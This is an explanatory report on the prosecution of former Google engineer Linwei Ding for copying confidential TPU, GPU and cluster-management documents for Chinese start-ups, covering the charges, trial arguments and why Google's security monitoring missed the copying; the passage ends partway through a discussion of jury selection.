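# The prosecution of Linwei Ding for stealing Google's AI trade secrets

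## The charges and the technology they concerned

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is a former Google software engineer. US prosecutors accused him of copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese start-ups: Rongshu, which offered him the post of chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, which he founded. A federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted him on 5 March 2024 and replaced that indictment with a wider, superseding one on 4 February 2025. On 29 January 2026 a trial jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced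 to one year in prison minus one day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He was appealing as of 19 October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, and part of his job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do very many calculations at once) run efficiently for AI. He therefore had permission to read confidential documents about the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them. Prosecutors accused him of copying such documents into a notes application on his work laptop and uploading them to a personal account.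 They did not accuse him of breaking into Google's systems.

### Google's AI supercomputers

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous volume of text, code, images and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers as they go. No single chip can hold a modern model or train one in a reasonable time. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, engineers usually solve this by clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips that work on different parts of the job simultaneously, and this can cut training from years to perhaps weeks. The documents at issue in the case are mostly about how Google does this.

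Google's own chip for the purpose is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists its four main components. The TensorCore is the main processor and accounts for most of the chip's speed. A second processor, which Google has called BarnaCore or SparseCore, handles calculations on data in which most of the values are zero. These calculations, known as sparse computation, make up a large part of some kinds of AI work. The third component is an interface to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory from which the chip fetches its data. The fourth is the inter-chip interconnect, a link Google designed to pass data between TPUs. A large group of TPUs could not share one job without it.

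Google mounts several TPUs in a machine of its own design, puts many machines on a rack and wires the racks together. Layers of Google software manage the resources inside each TPU and the traffic between TPUs, and divide the whole collection among jobs. Google trains its Gemini models on this equipment and rents part of it to other companies through Google Cloud.

GPUs do similar work, but Google buys them from an outside supplier. The indictments do not name the supplier, but The Wire China reported that Ding worked with Nvidia GPUs. Google owns the technology around the chip: the machines that hold several GPUs each, the system that supplies thousands of them with power, cooling and network connections, and the software that makes them work together. The GPU secrets described in the charges concern this surrounding technology, not the design of the GPU.

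Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves them idle. Google therefore fits its GPU systems with a SmartNIC, a network interface card that handles network traffic in place of the server's central processor. The card includes Google's own chip component, designed to move large amounts of data over large networks with little delay.

The Cluster Management System sits above all this hardware, organising the waiting jobs, ranking them by priority and assigning them to chips. Prosecutors called it the "brain" of Google's supercomputing data centres. It is particularly relevant to the case because Zhisuan also proposed to develop a cluster management system. In November 2023 Ding circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to experience with Google's platform of ten thousand "cards" (processor boards) and included the words "we just need to replicate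 and upgrade it".

### From four counts to fourteen

The March 2024 indictment contained four counts of theft of trade secrets. Two concerned the chip architecture and software design of TPUs, one for version 4 and one for version 6. Another covered the hardware, software, system management and performance of the GPUs in Google's data centres, and the last covered the design of the Cluster Management System. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files, including the charged secrets.

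Eleven months later the superseding indictment sorted the material afresh into seven categories of trade secret and alleged more than 1,000 files. In plain words, the categories are:

1. the inner workings of the TPU's four main components, down to instruction sets and details of implementation;
2. the design, performance and operation of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems that Google builds from them;
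3. the design of the software that manages TPUs, lets them communicate and shares them out among jobs;
4. the design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems;
5. the design of the software that lets GPUs communicate and shares them out among jobs;
6. the specifications of Google's own chip component on the SmartNIC;
7. the design of the networking software that works with the SmartNIC.

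Prosecutors charged each category twice, once as theft of trade secrets (counts one to seven) and once as economic espionage (counts eight to fourteen). They added the SmartNIC material and dropped the TPU version numbers and the separate count for the Cluster Management System, although they still described that system at length in the introduction. Of the seven categories, the two closest to that system cover software that allocates TPUs and GPUs to jobs.

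None of the seven categories includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies a model's weights can run that model as soon as they have suitable chips. The documents in this case describe how Google designs, connects and manages the machines on which it trains models, so someone who copied them would still have to buy or make the hardware, write the software and do the training. The two sides argued at trial about how much the documents would shorten that work.

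The fourteen counts in the superseding indictment all run from the first days of June 2022 to 17 April 2023. To support the espionage counts, prosecutors added a passage on Ding's wish to benefit the Chinese government. It describes three documents from November and December 2023, at least seven months after the charged period ended: a presentation citing Chinese policies on AI, an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal Zhisuan memo about possible state customers. After the trial, Judge Chhabria repeatedly raised this gap, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

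### What each offence requires

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and require a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. They cover much the same acts, including stealing a secret, copying or uploading it without authorisation, and receiving it knowing it was stolen. The table takes the elements of each offence from the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023) and *Economic espionage* (2021), and the maximum penalties for an individual on each count from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

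| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent to turn the secret to that person's economic benefit | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit that body, economically or otherwise |
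| Injury to the owner | The taker must intend or know that the offence will injure the owner | No such requirement |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in, or meant for, interstate or foreign commerce | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |

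Sections 1831 and 1832 differ on who must be meant to benefit, and this is the difference that matters in Ding's case. An engineer who copies his employer's designs to help his own start-up falls within section 1832, wherever the start-up is based, because "anyone other than the owner" includes the engineer himself. Under section 1831, the intended beneficiary must be a foreign state or something close to one, such as a foreign instrumentality, which is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. A company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese.

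Prosecutors did not allege in the superseding indictment that the Chinese government owned or controlled Rongshu or Zhisuan. They relied instead on the customers Zhisuan hoped to win, which included government agencies and universities, according to the internal memo. Unlike the theft counts, the espionage counts therefore required them to show not only that Ding wanted his company to succeed, but also that he intended or knew that the copying would benefit a state body.

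Neither section requires that the intended benefit actually occur. Copying or uploading a secret with the necessary intent completes the crime, even if nobody else ever sees the document. This was important for the prosecution, which offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

The fourteen counts carried a combined maximum of 175 years in prison. Ding was unlikely to receive a sentence that long, because defendants typically serve sentences on several counts at the same time. After the judge removed the espionage counts, each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years.

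### How much he copied

Published figures for what Ding took range from 105 to 14,000, and the reports do not always make clear what they are counting. Some figures cover everything he copied, while others cover only the part that prosecutors charged as trade secrets.

Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that Ding had uploaded more than 500 files containing confidential Google information, and in the 2025 superseding indictment they raised the figure to more than 1,000. Both figures include files whether or not prosecutors called the information in them a trade secret. Both also cover the same personal account and the same period of uploading, from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, so the increase does not mean that Ding copied more files between the indictments. Prosecutors did not explain the increase in the superseding indictment. Most likely, investigators had worked through more of the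 account, whose contents the FBI had obtained under a search warrant in January 2024.

By the time of the trial, the government had counted 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported. The count covers everything Ding transferred from the spring of 2022 to the spring of 2023 and is consistent with the "more than 1,000" in the superseding indictment. Much of the material consisted of screenshots, of which The Wire China counted 4,374 in the uploads.

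At trial, the lawyers argued over a much smaller set of 105 documents that the government said contained trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that prosecutors divided the 105 among the seven categories and that jurors had to mark on the verdict form which of them they believed to be stolen secrets. According to The Wire China, Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months of copying, from May to July 2022, including 55 of the 105 alleged secrets.

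After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gave another figure, stating that Ding had stolen "more than two thousand pages" of confidential information containing Google's AI trade secrets. This is lower than the 14,000 pages because it counts only the charged material. The Wire China gave the exact number of pages that the government alleged to contain trade secrets, 2,425. If those are the pages of the 105 documents, as they seem to be, the charged secrets made up about one in twelve of the documents Ding copied and roughly a sixth of the pages. The charged documents were also longer, averaging about 23 pages each, compared with about ten for the rest.

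On the first day of the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding had transferred over 14,000 "files", which must be a mistake for "pages". In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed 66 files that Ding had just uploaded to a second personal account. The totals above all end in spring 2023, so they don't include these files.

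## How the files were copied and how Google found out

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse it to harm the organisation. When an outsider gets in by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, defenders can look for signs of the break-in. Ding already had permission to read about Google's data centres, so opening the documents looked like ordinary work, and Google's best chance of catching him was to notice what he did with them next. On and off for almost a year, he pasted their contents into notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

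### Rongshu

Ding had been looking for work in China long before the first of those uploads. The Wire China traced his search to August 2020, a little over a year after he joined Google, when he began exchanging WeChat messages with a recruiter. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, but none of the introductions led to a job. Meituan, the delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research. After another interview, the feedback was that Google builds most of its own infrastructure and that its engineers may not adapt well elsewhere.

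In April 2022 the recruiter passed Ding an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up working on data security and encryption. Ding and Yuan spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 PDFs, the earliest upload that prosecutors identified. In June Rongshu formally offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), with an annual bonus and shares. Ding accepted and did not tell Google.

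Ding started uploading the files after the talks had begun but before he had the offer. His lawyers said the notes were a personal record to help him remember his work, and he had kept notes on his work laptop since his first day at Google, about self-help books as well as chips. That explains why he took notes better than why he began moving them to a personal account in the month he first spoke to Yuan.

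In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's internal website, and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said he would rather wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked whether the material was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge stopped being confidential once they left the job. Ding was still working for Google and stayed there for another sixteen months.

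Ding flew to China on 29 October 2022 and stayed until 25 March 2023. From December he joined meetings with investors to raise money for Rongshu, according to the Department of Justice's superseding indictment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, and he and Yuan turned their attention to large language models. By February they had a document called "Plan C", a plan to buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's, and build a supercomputer that could train such a model. In March they hired a consultancy to help them raise between $5 million and $8 million for the project, which Yuan named Zhisuan, or "smart computing".

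In April they pitched it to IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. None of them invested, and Sinovation wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work. At trial, prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, Bloomberg Government reported. Judge Chhabria later wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant the uploads to benefit himself and Zhisuan, in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

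### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023 and seems to have stopped working with Yuan at about the same time. Accounts of the case differ on when Zhisuan was founded because the company took shape in stages. Its name came from the spring project with Yuan. Ding was acting as chief executive by 30 May, when he applied to MiraclePlus on its behalf, and he incorporated the company in October.

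MiraclePlus is a start-up incubator, a firm that gives young companies training, contacts and a first investment. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it in 2019 after leading the short-lived Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator. Its standard investment was $300,000 for a seven per cent stake.

Prosecutors alleged that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. MiraclePlus asked for a demonstration video with the application. On 19 August Ding uploaded one from his work computer to his personal account and opened it to anyone with the link. An executive at MiraclePlus watched it three days later. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. MiraclePlus also asked for referees, and Ding named Aamer Mahmood, a Google vice-president three levels above him who had never met him. Prosecutors said Ding himself had set up the email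 account he listed for Mahmood. When an intern at MiraclePlus wrote to it asking for a call, the intern received a friendly reply requesting a telephone call instead of a video call. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but Ding joined the programme at the end of August.

That autumn he hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and travelled around China meeting possible partners, some of them state-owned. His messages from these weeks are mostly cheerful, but when a colleague admired their pitch, he replied that he would not dare go back to the United States for some time. He signed MiraclePlus's investment agreement on 20 November and presented Zhisuan at its investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built, or could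 build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of processor boards. MiraclePlus published an account of the event the next day and added that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were using the platform he had built at Google. Ding was a mid-level engineer, and prosecutors told the jury that he had lied to investors about his credentials.

In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the incubator MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds and a company that one of the funds owns, saying MiraclePlus had given financial or other support connected to the theft, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). This seems slightly inconsistent with the trial, where prosecutors presented MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding had misled. The department's finding against Zhisuan, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to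 ex-Google engineer* (2026), concerned theft on or after 5 January 2023. It therefore covers the uploads of early 2023 but not those of the previous summer.

### December 2023

On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded 66 files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google's security staff noticed the uploads. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

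Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, held a video call with Ding on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark, that Ding looked slightly dishevelled and that he did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had uploaded the files as evidence of the work he had done, and that he neither had another job nor was looking for one. He then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, declaring that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Fuller closed the case, but the more than 1,000 files Ding had uploaded earlier were still in the first account.

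Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January 2024. In December he also downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. The Department of Justice dated the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it came after the affidavit, whose legal weight became a separate dispute. He returned to California late in December and emailed his manager on the 26th to resign, giving 5 January as his last day. On the 28th he tried to open several internal documents, including some he had no permission to see.

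Late that night someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. The source of the tip is not public. Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network within about an hour. Its investigators then went through his activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The indictment dates this discovery to 29 December.

Ding's laptop still worked after Google suspended his network access. At 7:30 that morning he entered the Sunnyvale campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop, emptied the trash folder and removed the voice changer. Google locked the laptop remotely about half an hour after that. Ding then wrote to his supervisor from his personal email account, saying that there must have been a mistake and asking for help lifting the suspension.

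Google's staff collected the laptop and a work phone from Ding's home on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI the next day. The FBI learned of his flight, obtained a warrant within hours and broke down his door at about six the following morning, a day before he was due to leave. Agents took his passport and devices. A week later they searched both of his personal accounts under a second warrant and found the files still in the first account.

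### How each safeguard performed

Prosecutors described Google's safeguards in detail in the superseding indictment because they had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Most of those safeguards failed to catch Ding, which did not by itself make them unreasonable in law.

Google limited access to the charged documents to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding. His lawyers argued that this rule was loose, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026). A tighter rule would probably not have stopped Ding, who worked on both TPUs and GPUs and needed to know how they fitted together. The permission system refused him some documents on 28 December, but the refusals did not alert the security team.

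Google's best chance of catching the copying was its data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs file transfers out of an organisation's network. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, testified that the software missed the copying because it relied on information attached to a document, such as identifiers of its authors and the internal folder it came from. Copying and pasting removed this information, so the software had little to distinguish the resulting PDF from a private file. The volume of transfers also made the copying harder to spot, because Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads from company devices each day. If each file counted as one event, Ding's first batch made up about one in 46,000 of a day's total.

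These difficulties only partly explain why Google missed the earlier uploads. Many of the uploaded files had names that matched internal codenames for Google's most advanced AI chips. Searching uploads to personal accounts for those names would not have required any of the information Ding had stripped out. The search might have produced false alarms, though surely far fewer than six million a day. Google's monitoring could detect at least some uploads to personal accounts, since it picked up the 66 files uploaded in December 2023 within six days.

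Google's security system failed to flag that Ding's badge was being used in California while his laptop was in China. The system compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where the employee's account connected to the network, and was meant to notify the security team of a mismatch. Before leaving for China, Ding had given his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time, which she did on 4, 6 and 8 December. The scans would have suggested to a manager glancing at attendance records that he was in the office, but they also created the mismatch that should have triggered an alert. Google found out about the scans only on 29 December, when investigators watched footage from the building's entrance.

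The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another. If so, badge records had become unreliable evidence of where employees were, and the security team may have learned to discount them after false alarms, although no witness said this in the published testimony.

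Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China. The limits did not prevent the upload of 2 December, which Ding made from China. They may have had more effect during his first long stay there. Both batches of charged documents described at trial seem to fall outside that stay, one in the summer of 2022 and the other around April 2023, after he had returned to California. But Ding was also looking for investors around the time of the second batch, which is enough to explain its timing.

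The remaining safeguards were signed undertakings and training. In his employment agreement of February 2019, Ding promised to keep Google's information in strict confidence, to retain no copies after leaving and to do no outside work that competed with Google's business. He signed the code of conduct on his second day, and Google required all its staff to take training on protecting its secrets. Such measures make the rules clear to honest employees and make it hard for a dishonest one to plead ignorance later, but they cannot detect a breach. The affidavit of 8 December was harmful as a safeguard, because Fuller relied on it to close the case when Google could have checked it against its own logs.

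### Whether detection failed

The table measures the delays, taking 29 December 2023 as the day on which Google discovered the main copying.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First upload, 21 May 2022 | Discovery | 587 |
| Last upload to the first account, 2 May 2023 | Discovery | 241 |
| Investor presentation, 24 November 2023 | Discovery | 35 |
| Affidavit, 8 December 2023 | Discovery | 21 |
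| Discovery | Ding's booked flight, 7 January 2024 | 9 |

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who follows Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, reporting it and testifying, but adds that the ruling does not exonerate the company's security. After the verdict, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office praised the collaboration with companies such as Google.

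Once Google had the tip, its logs were complete enough for investigators to reconstruct uploads that Ding had made nineteen months earlier. They could also trace the demonstration video, the voice changer and his attempt to delete the evidence. Ding deleted the PDFs from the laptop, but the FBI recovered the copies in his personal account.

Google's own monitoring found 66 files and missed more than 1,000. The company learned of the rest because an outsider told it about a public event held five weeks earlier. Recovering the files could not prove that no other copies existed. The documents apparently went no further, but that depended on Ding, who could have passed them on at any time in those nineteen months.

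Google's handling of the 21 days after the affidavit is the hardest part to defend. Investigators found the main copying by searching Ding's network history, and the relevant part of that history was already seven months old when Fuller interviewed him. Google presumably deals with many employees who upload something they should not, and it can't fully investigate each one. But Ding had just moved dozens of company files to a personal account, and searching his earlier uploads would have been a modest next step. Because nobody did that search, Ding had time to download the trade secrets to his own computer and book a flight. His resignation, 18 days after he had assured an investigator that he was staying, might also have led Google to reopen the matter, but the tip arrived two days later, so we can't know.

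### Design documents and model weights

Google has said little in public about lessons from the case. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) printed the company's statement after the verdict, from Lee-Anne Mulholland, its vice-president of regulatory affairs. She thanked the jury and said the verdict sent a clear message about stealing trade secrets, but did not mention any change to Google's security.

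The trade-press article *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case*, in eSecurity Planet, advised other companies to review their insider-threat programmes, monitor more closely for data leaving the network and enforce "least privilege", which means giving each employee only the access the job requires. This is standard advice, but the case supports closer monitoring more than tighter access, because Ding's job gave him a reason to read much of what he took. Google might have caught him earlier by checking the content or names of uploaded files, or by searching for other uploads whenever it confirmed one to a personal account.

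It is less obvious how far this applies to model weights. Ding could copy the design documents because engineers have to read them to do their work, and anything a person can read on a screen can be retyped or photographed. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers that hardly anyone needs to look at, and they can fill hundreds of gigabytes, far too much to paste into a notes application. A developer can therefore keep them on a small number of machines, let staff run the model without being able to copy the file, and block or slow any very large transfer out. These measures would not have caught an engineer uploading a few thousand pages of PDFs.

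The information in engineering documents also differs from model weights in how much of it a departing employee can remember. Ding told Yuan that an engineer takes knowledge with him, which is true, though it badly describes what Ding was doing at the time. Someone who has spent years on Google's clusters will remember a good part of how they work, and no monitoring software can prevent that, but nobody can memorise a model's weights. Ding's case is therefore fairly strong evidence about how a large AI developer can lose its engineering documents, but weak evidence about whether it could lose a model.

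## Whether the theft was proved

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents. He was allowed to read them but not to upload them to a personal account, so the defence had little to gain by disputing the copying. It argued instead that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding had not meant to profit from them. "Yes, Linwei took notes. Yes, he started a business in China," Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, told the jury in her opening statement, according to The Wire China. She then asked what connected the two.

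### The trial

Judge Vince Chhabria presided over the 11-day trial in San Francisco, which opened on 12 January 2026. The 16 jurors, including four alternates, were 11 women and five men, among them healthcare professionals, teachers and a part-time chef, according to Miller's *Jurors chosen for US trial of former Google engineer* (2026). They had to rely on witnesses to explain what was secret about a chip's instruction set. The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts the next day, after less than three hours of deliberation. Jurors said afterwards that they had based the verdict on the kind of information he took and the way he took it, according to Miller's *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (2026).

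Krsulich described the case as two powerful entities combining against one man, and told jurors that being a bad employee was not a crime. On the trial's third day, Chhabria warned the defence that portraying Google and the government as in cahoots created a "grave danger" that he would admit an FBI interview with Ding that he had earlier excluded, according to Eslinger's *Google Ex-Staffer Attys In 'Grave Danger' Of Testimony Misstep* (2026). Agents had held the interview on the day they searched Ding's house, and Chhabria had excluded it because they had not read Ding his rights and Ding could not reasonably have thought he was free to leave.

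In that interview, Ding told the agents he understood "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors, and that he took the notes "only for my career". His answers fit the defence's account that the notes were personal, but they would also have helped the prosecution, since helping Ding's career could count as benefiting someone other than Google.

### Whether the documents were secret

Krsulich argued that the 105 charged documents met none of the requirements for a trade secret because they were not secret, Google had not protected them reasonably, and they had no value of their own. On secrecy, she mainly argued that Google had already described much of the technology in patents. A patent grants a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how an invention works, so whatever a patent discloses is no longer secret.

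This argument works against only some of the documents. A patent on a method of connecting chips need not include the chips' internal specifications or implementation details, which are the kind of material prosecutors listed in the first category. Someone has to compare a patent with the document itself to know whether it defeats a particular trade secret claim.

The defence complained that prosecutors had made this comparison difficult by not saying which parts of each document were secret. The Department of Justice replied that the complaint misunderstood both the law and the secrets at issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026). The complaint has some practical merit, because the charged documents seem to have averaged about 23 pages, and jurors can't easily check that much engineering against a patent without knowing where to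 look. But a combination of parts can also be a trade secret. A document that explains how Google fits many parts together may contain something rivals don't know, even if Google has published several of the parts.

The defence also stressed that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents. Information does not become generally known just because many employees can see it, if they have promised to keep it confidential. The number of people with access is more relevant to whether Google took reasonable care to protect the information.

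### Whether Google's measures were reasonable

Prosecutors pointed to Google's contracts, training and monitoring, and to its rule limiting access by job duties. That rule is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure of 160,000 people with access, since they can't all have needed to know how a TPU works for their jobs.

Ding's lawyers also criticized how Google labelled its documents. Some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon image "Confidential". Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, told the jury in his closing argument that "no one seemed to know what the system was", Bloomberg Government reported.

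The defence had wanted more help on this point from James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer. In December 2025 Chhabria ruled that Pooley could testify about best practice in protecting trade secrets and the trade-offs companies face, but not about Google's own practices or its response to the copying, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025). The defence's lawyers would themselves have to persuade the jury that Google's protections fell short.

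The legal standard favoured the prosecution. Companies have to take "basic, good-faith measures", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*. Google's measures had gaps, but it bound its staff by contract, trained them and logged their file transfers. Poor labelling does not seem to have misled Ding, who told Yuan, Rongshu's chairman, in August 2022 that the documents were subject to confidentiality requirements.

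Eslinger's *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (2026) reports testimony about Ding's cutting and pasting. The testimony helped the prosecution show that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, since it meant Google had a system that an ordinary upload might have triggered. It is weaker evidence that Ding meant to hide anything, because the identifying information may have been lost as a side effect of his long habit of keeping notes.

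### Whether the documents had value

Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, and said the technology's value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent building it. Steve Novak, a defence expert witness, testified that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The defence finished its case on 27 January with a technical expert, apparently Novak, who also said the documents had minimal value to competitors, according to Eslinger's *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (2026).

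Isaac Pflaum, a software litigation specialist whom the defence also planned to call, had reached the same conclusion, that the files were not enough to recreate Google's systems. MLex reported that prosecutors had asked the judge to exclude his testimony. Two weeks before the trial, Chhabria doubted that a key defence expert, most likely Pflaum, "knows what he's talking about", but found the constitutional questions about excluding such a witness "unsettling", according to Swift and Miller's *Former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets faces US trial* (2025).

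The prosecution's experts said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build. This was a more modest claim than saying he could use them to replicate the system.

Novak may well have been right about replication, but the law does not require a trade secret to be a complete set of plans. Information has value if a rival would gain by learning it, for example by learning which designs Google had tried and settled on. The rival need not be Zhisuan, since a large chip designer could use documents that Ding and three employees could not. Novak's evidence therefore mattered less than the claim that the documents had minimal value to any competitor, and the jury had to choose between the experts on that claim.

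### Why the crime does not require use

Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had opened the notes after uploading them, although he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Fondo said the government was asking jurors to speculate about things Ding "apparently intended" but never did.

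These points are relevant to Ding's intent, but they are not a defence on their own, because the crime does not depend on later use. One practical reason is that much of the harm is done once a rival has used a secret, and the use may take place inside a private company in another country, where the owner will never see it. Courthouse News reported that Ding had raised a similar objection to the espionage charges before the trial, arguing that the crime required him to have disclosed the secrets, and that Chhabria rejected it.

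The rule also limits the prosecution, which must prove the defendant's intent at the time he took the secret. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said that by the time Ding downloaded the files in December 2023, "he already committed the crime", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. On this view, Ding's conduct that autumn could count against him only as evidence of his earlier intent.

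Suppose two engineers paste the same design documents into their notes and upload them to personal accounts. The first wants a record of his work to refresh his memory. He has probably broken his employment agreement, and his employer may dismiss or sue him, but he has not committed this crime because he does not intend to use the secrets for anyone's economic benefit or to injure the company. The second uploads the files while telling investors that his start-up can copy his employer's system. If he intends to use the files to help him do that, and knows it will injure his employer, he commits the crime when he uploads them, even if every investor turns him down and he never opens the files again.

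If the first engineer founded a company a year later and remembered the files, his new plan to use them would not make the old upload a crime. But if he then made new copies for his company, those copies might be a crime, because he would be acting with the required intent for the first time.

### Ding's intent

Ding's uploads from the spring of 2023 look like the second engineer's. He was pitching a supercomputing company to investors who wanted more technical detail, and he uploaded more of Google's documents. The uploads from May to July 2022, which included about half of the charged documents, are harder to classify because Zhisuan did not yet exist and Rongshu worked mainly on data security. But the Department of Justice alleged in the superseding indictment that Rongshu also aimed to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Files about Google's GPU systems would have been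 useful to Ding as Rongshu's incoming chief technology officer. The evidence for 2022 is therefore circumstantial but still fairly strong.

The defence went further in its closing argument, claiming that Ding could not have replicated Google's technology and had not intended to, according to Miller's *Fate of Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Prosecutors were in a slightly awkward position because they called Ding a liar who had exaggerated his abilities to investors, yet relied on the same pitches as evidence of his intent.

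The two claims are compatible, because a man can exaggerate his skills and still hope to profit from his employer's documents. Someone who lacks the knowledge himself has more reason to take them. Chhabria later found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That finding concerns Ding's ability, and he could still have intended to benefit from the documents.

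Prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the offence would injure Google. Krsulich told jurors they would hear no evidence that Ding had used the technology to harm the company. But this element, too, depends on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. Google rents out its AI data centres, and it could lose some of the advantage of being the only company with the platform if another company sold a copy.

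### The claim about jury selection

Prosecuting a Chinese engineer for helping China was likely to raise questions about discrimination. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin as part of its "China Initiative", which the Biden administration ended in 2022. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, told Ding's jury that it was not a crime to want to help China succeed.

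After the verdict, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors because they were of Chinese descent. Berris explained in *Batson v. Kentucky and Federal Peremptory Challenge Law* (2022) that lawyers in a federal trial can ask the judge to remove a prospective juror for a stated cause, such as bias, or use a limited number of peremptory challenges, which normally require no stated reason. In *Batson*, the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using those challenges to exclude people because of their race.

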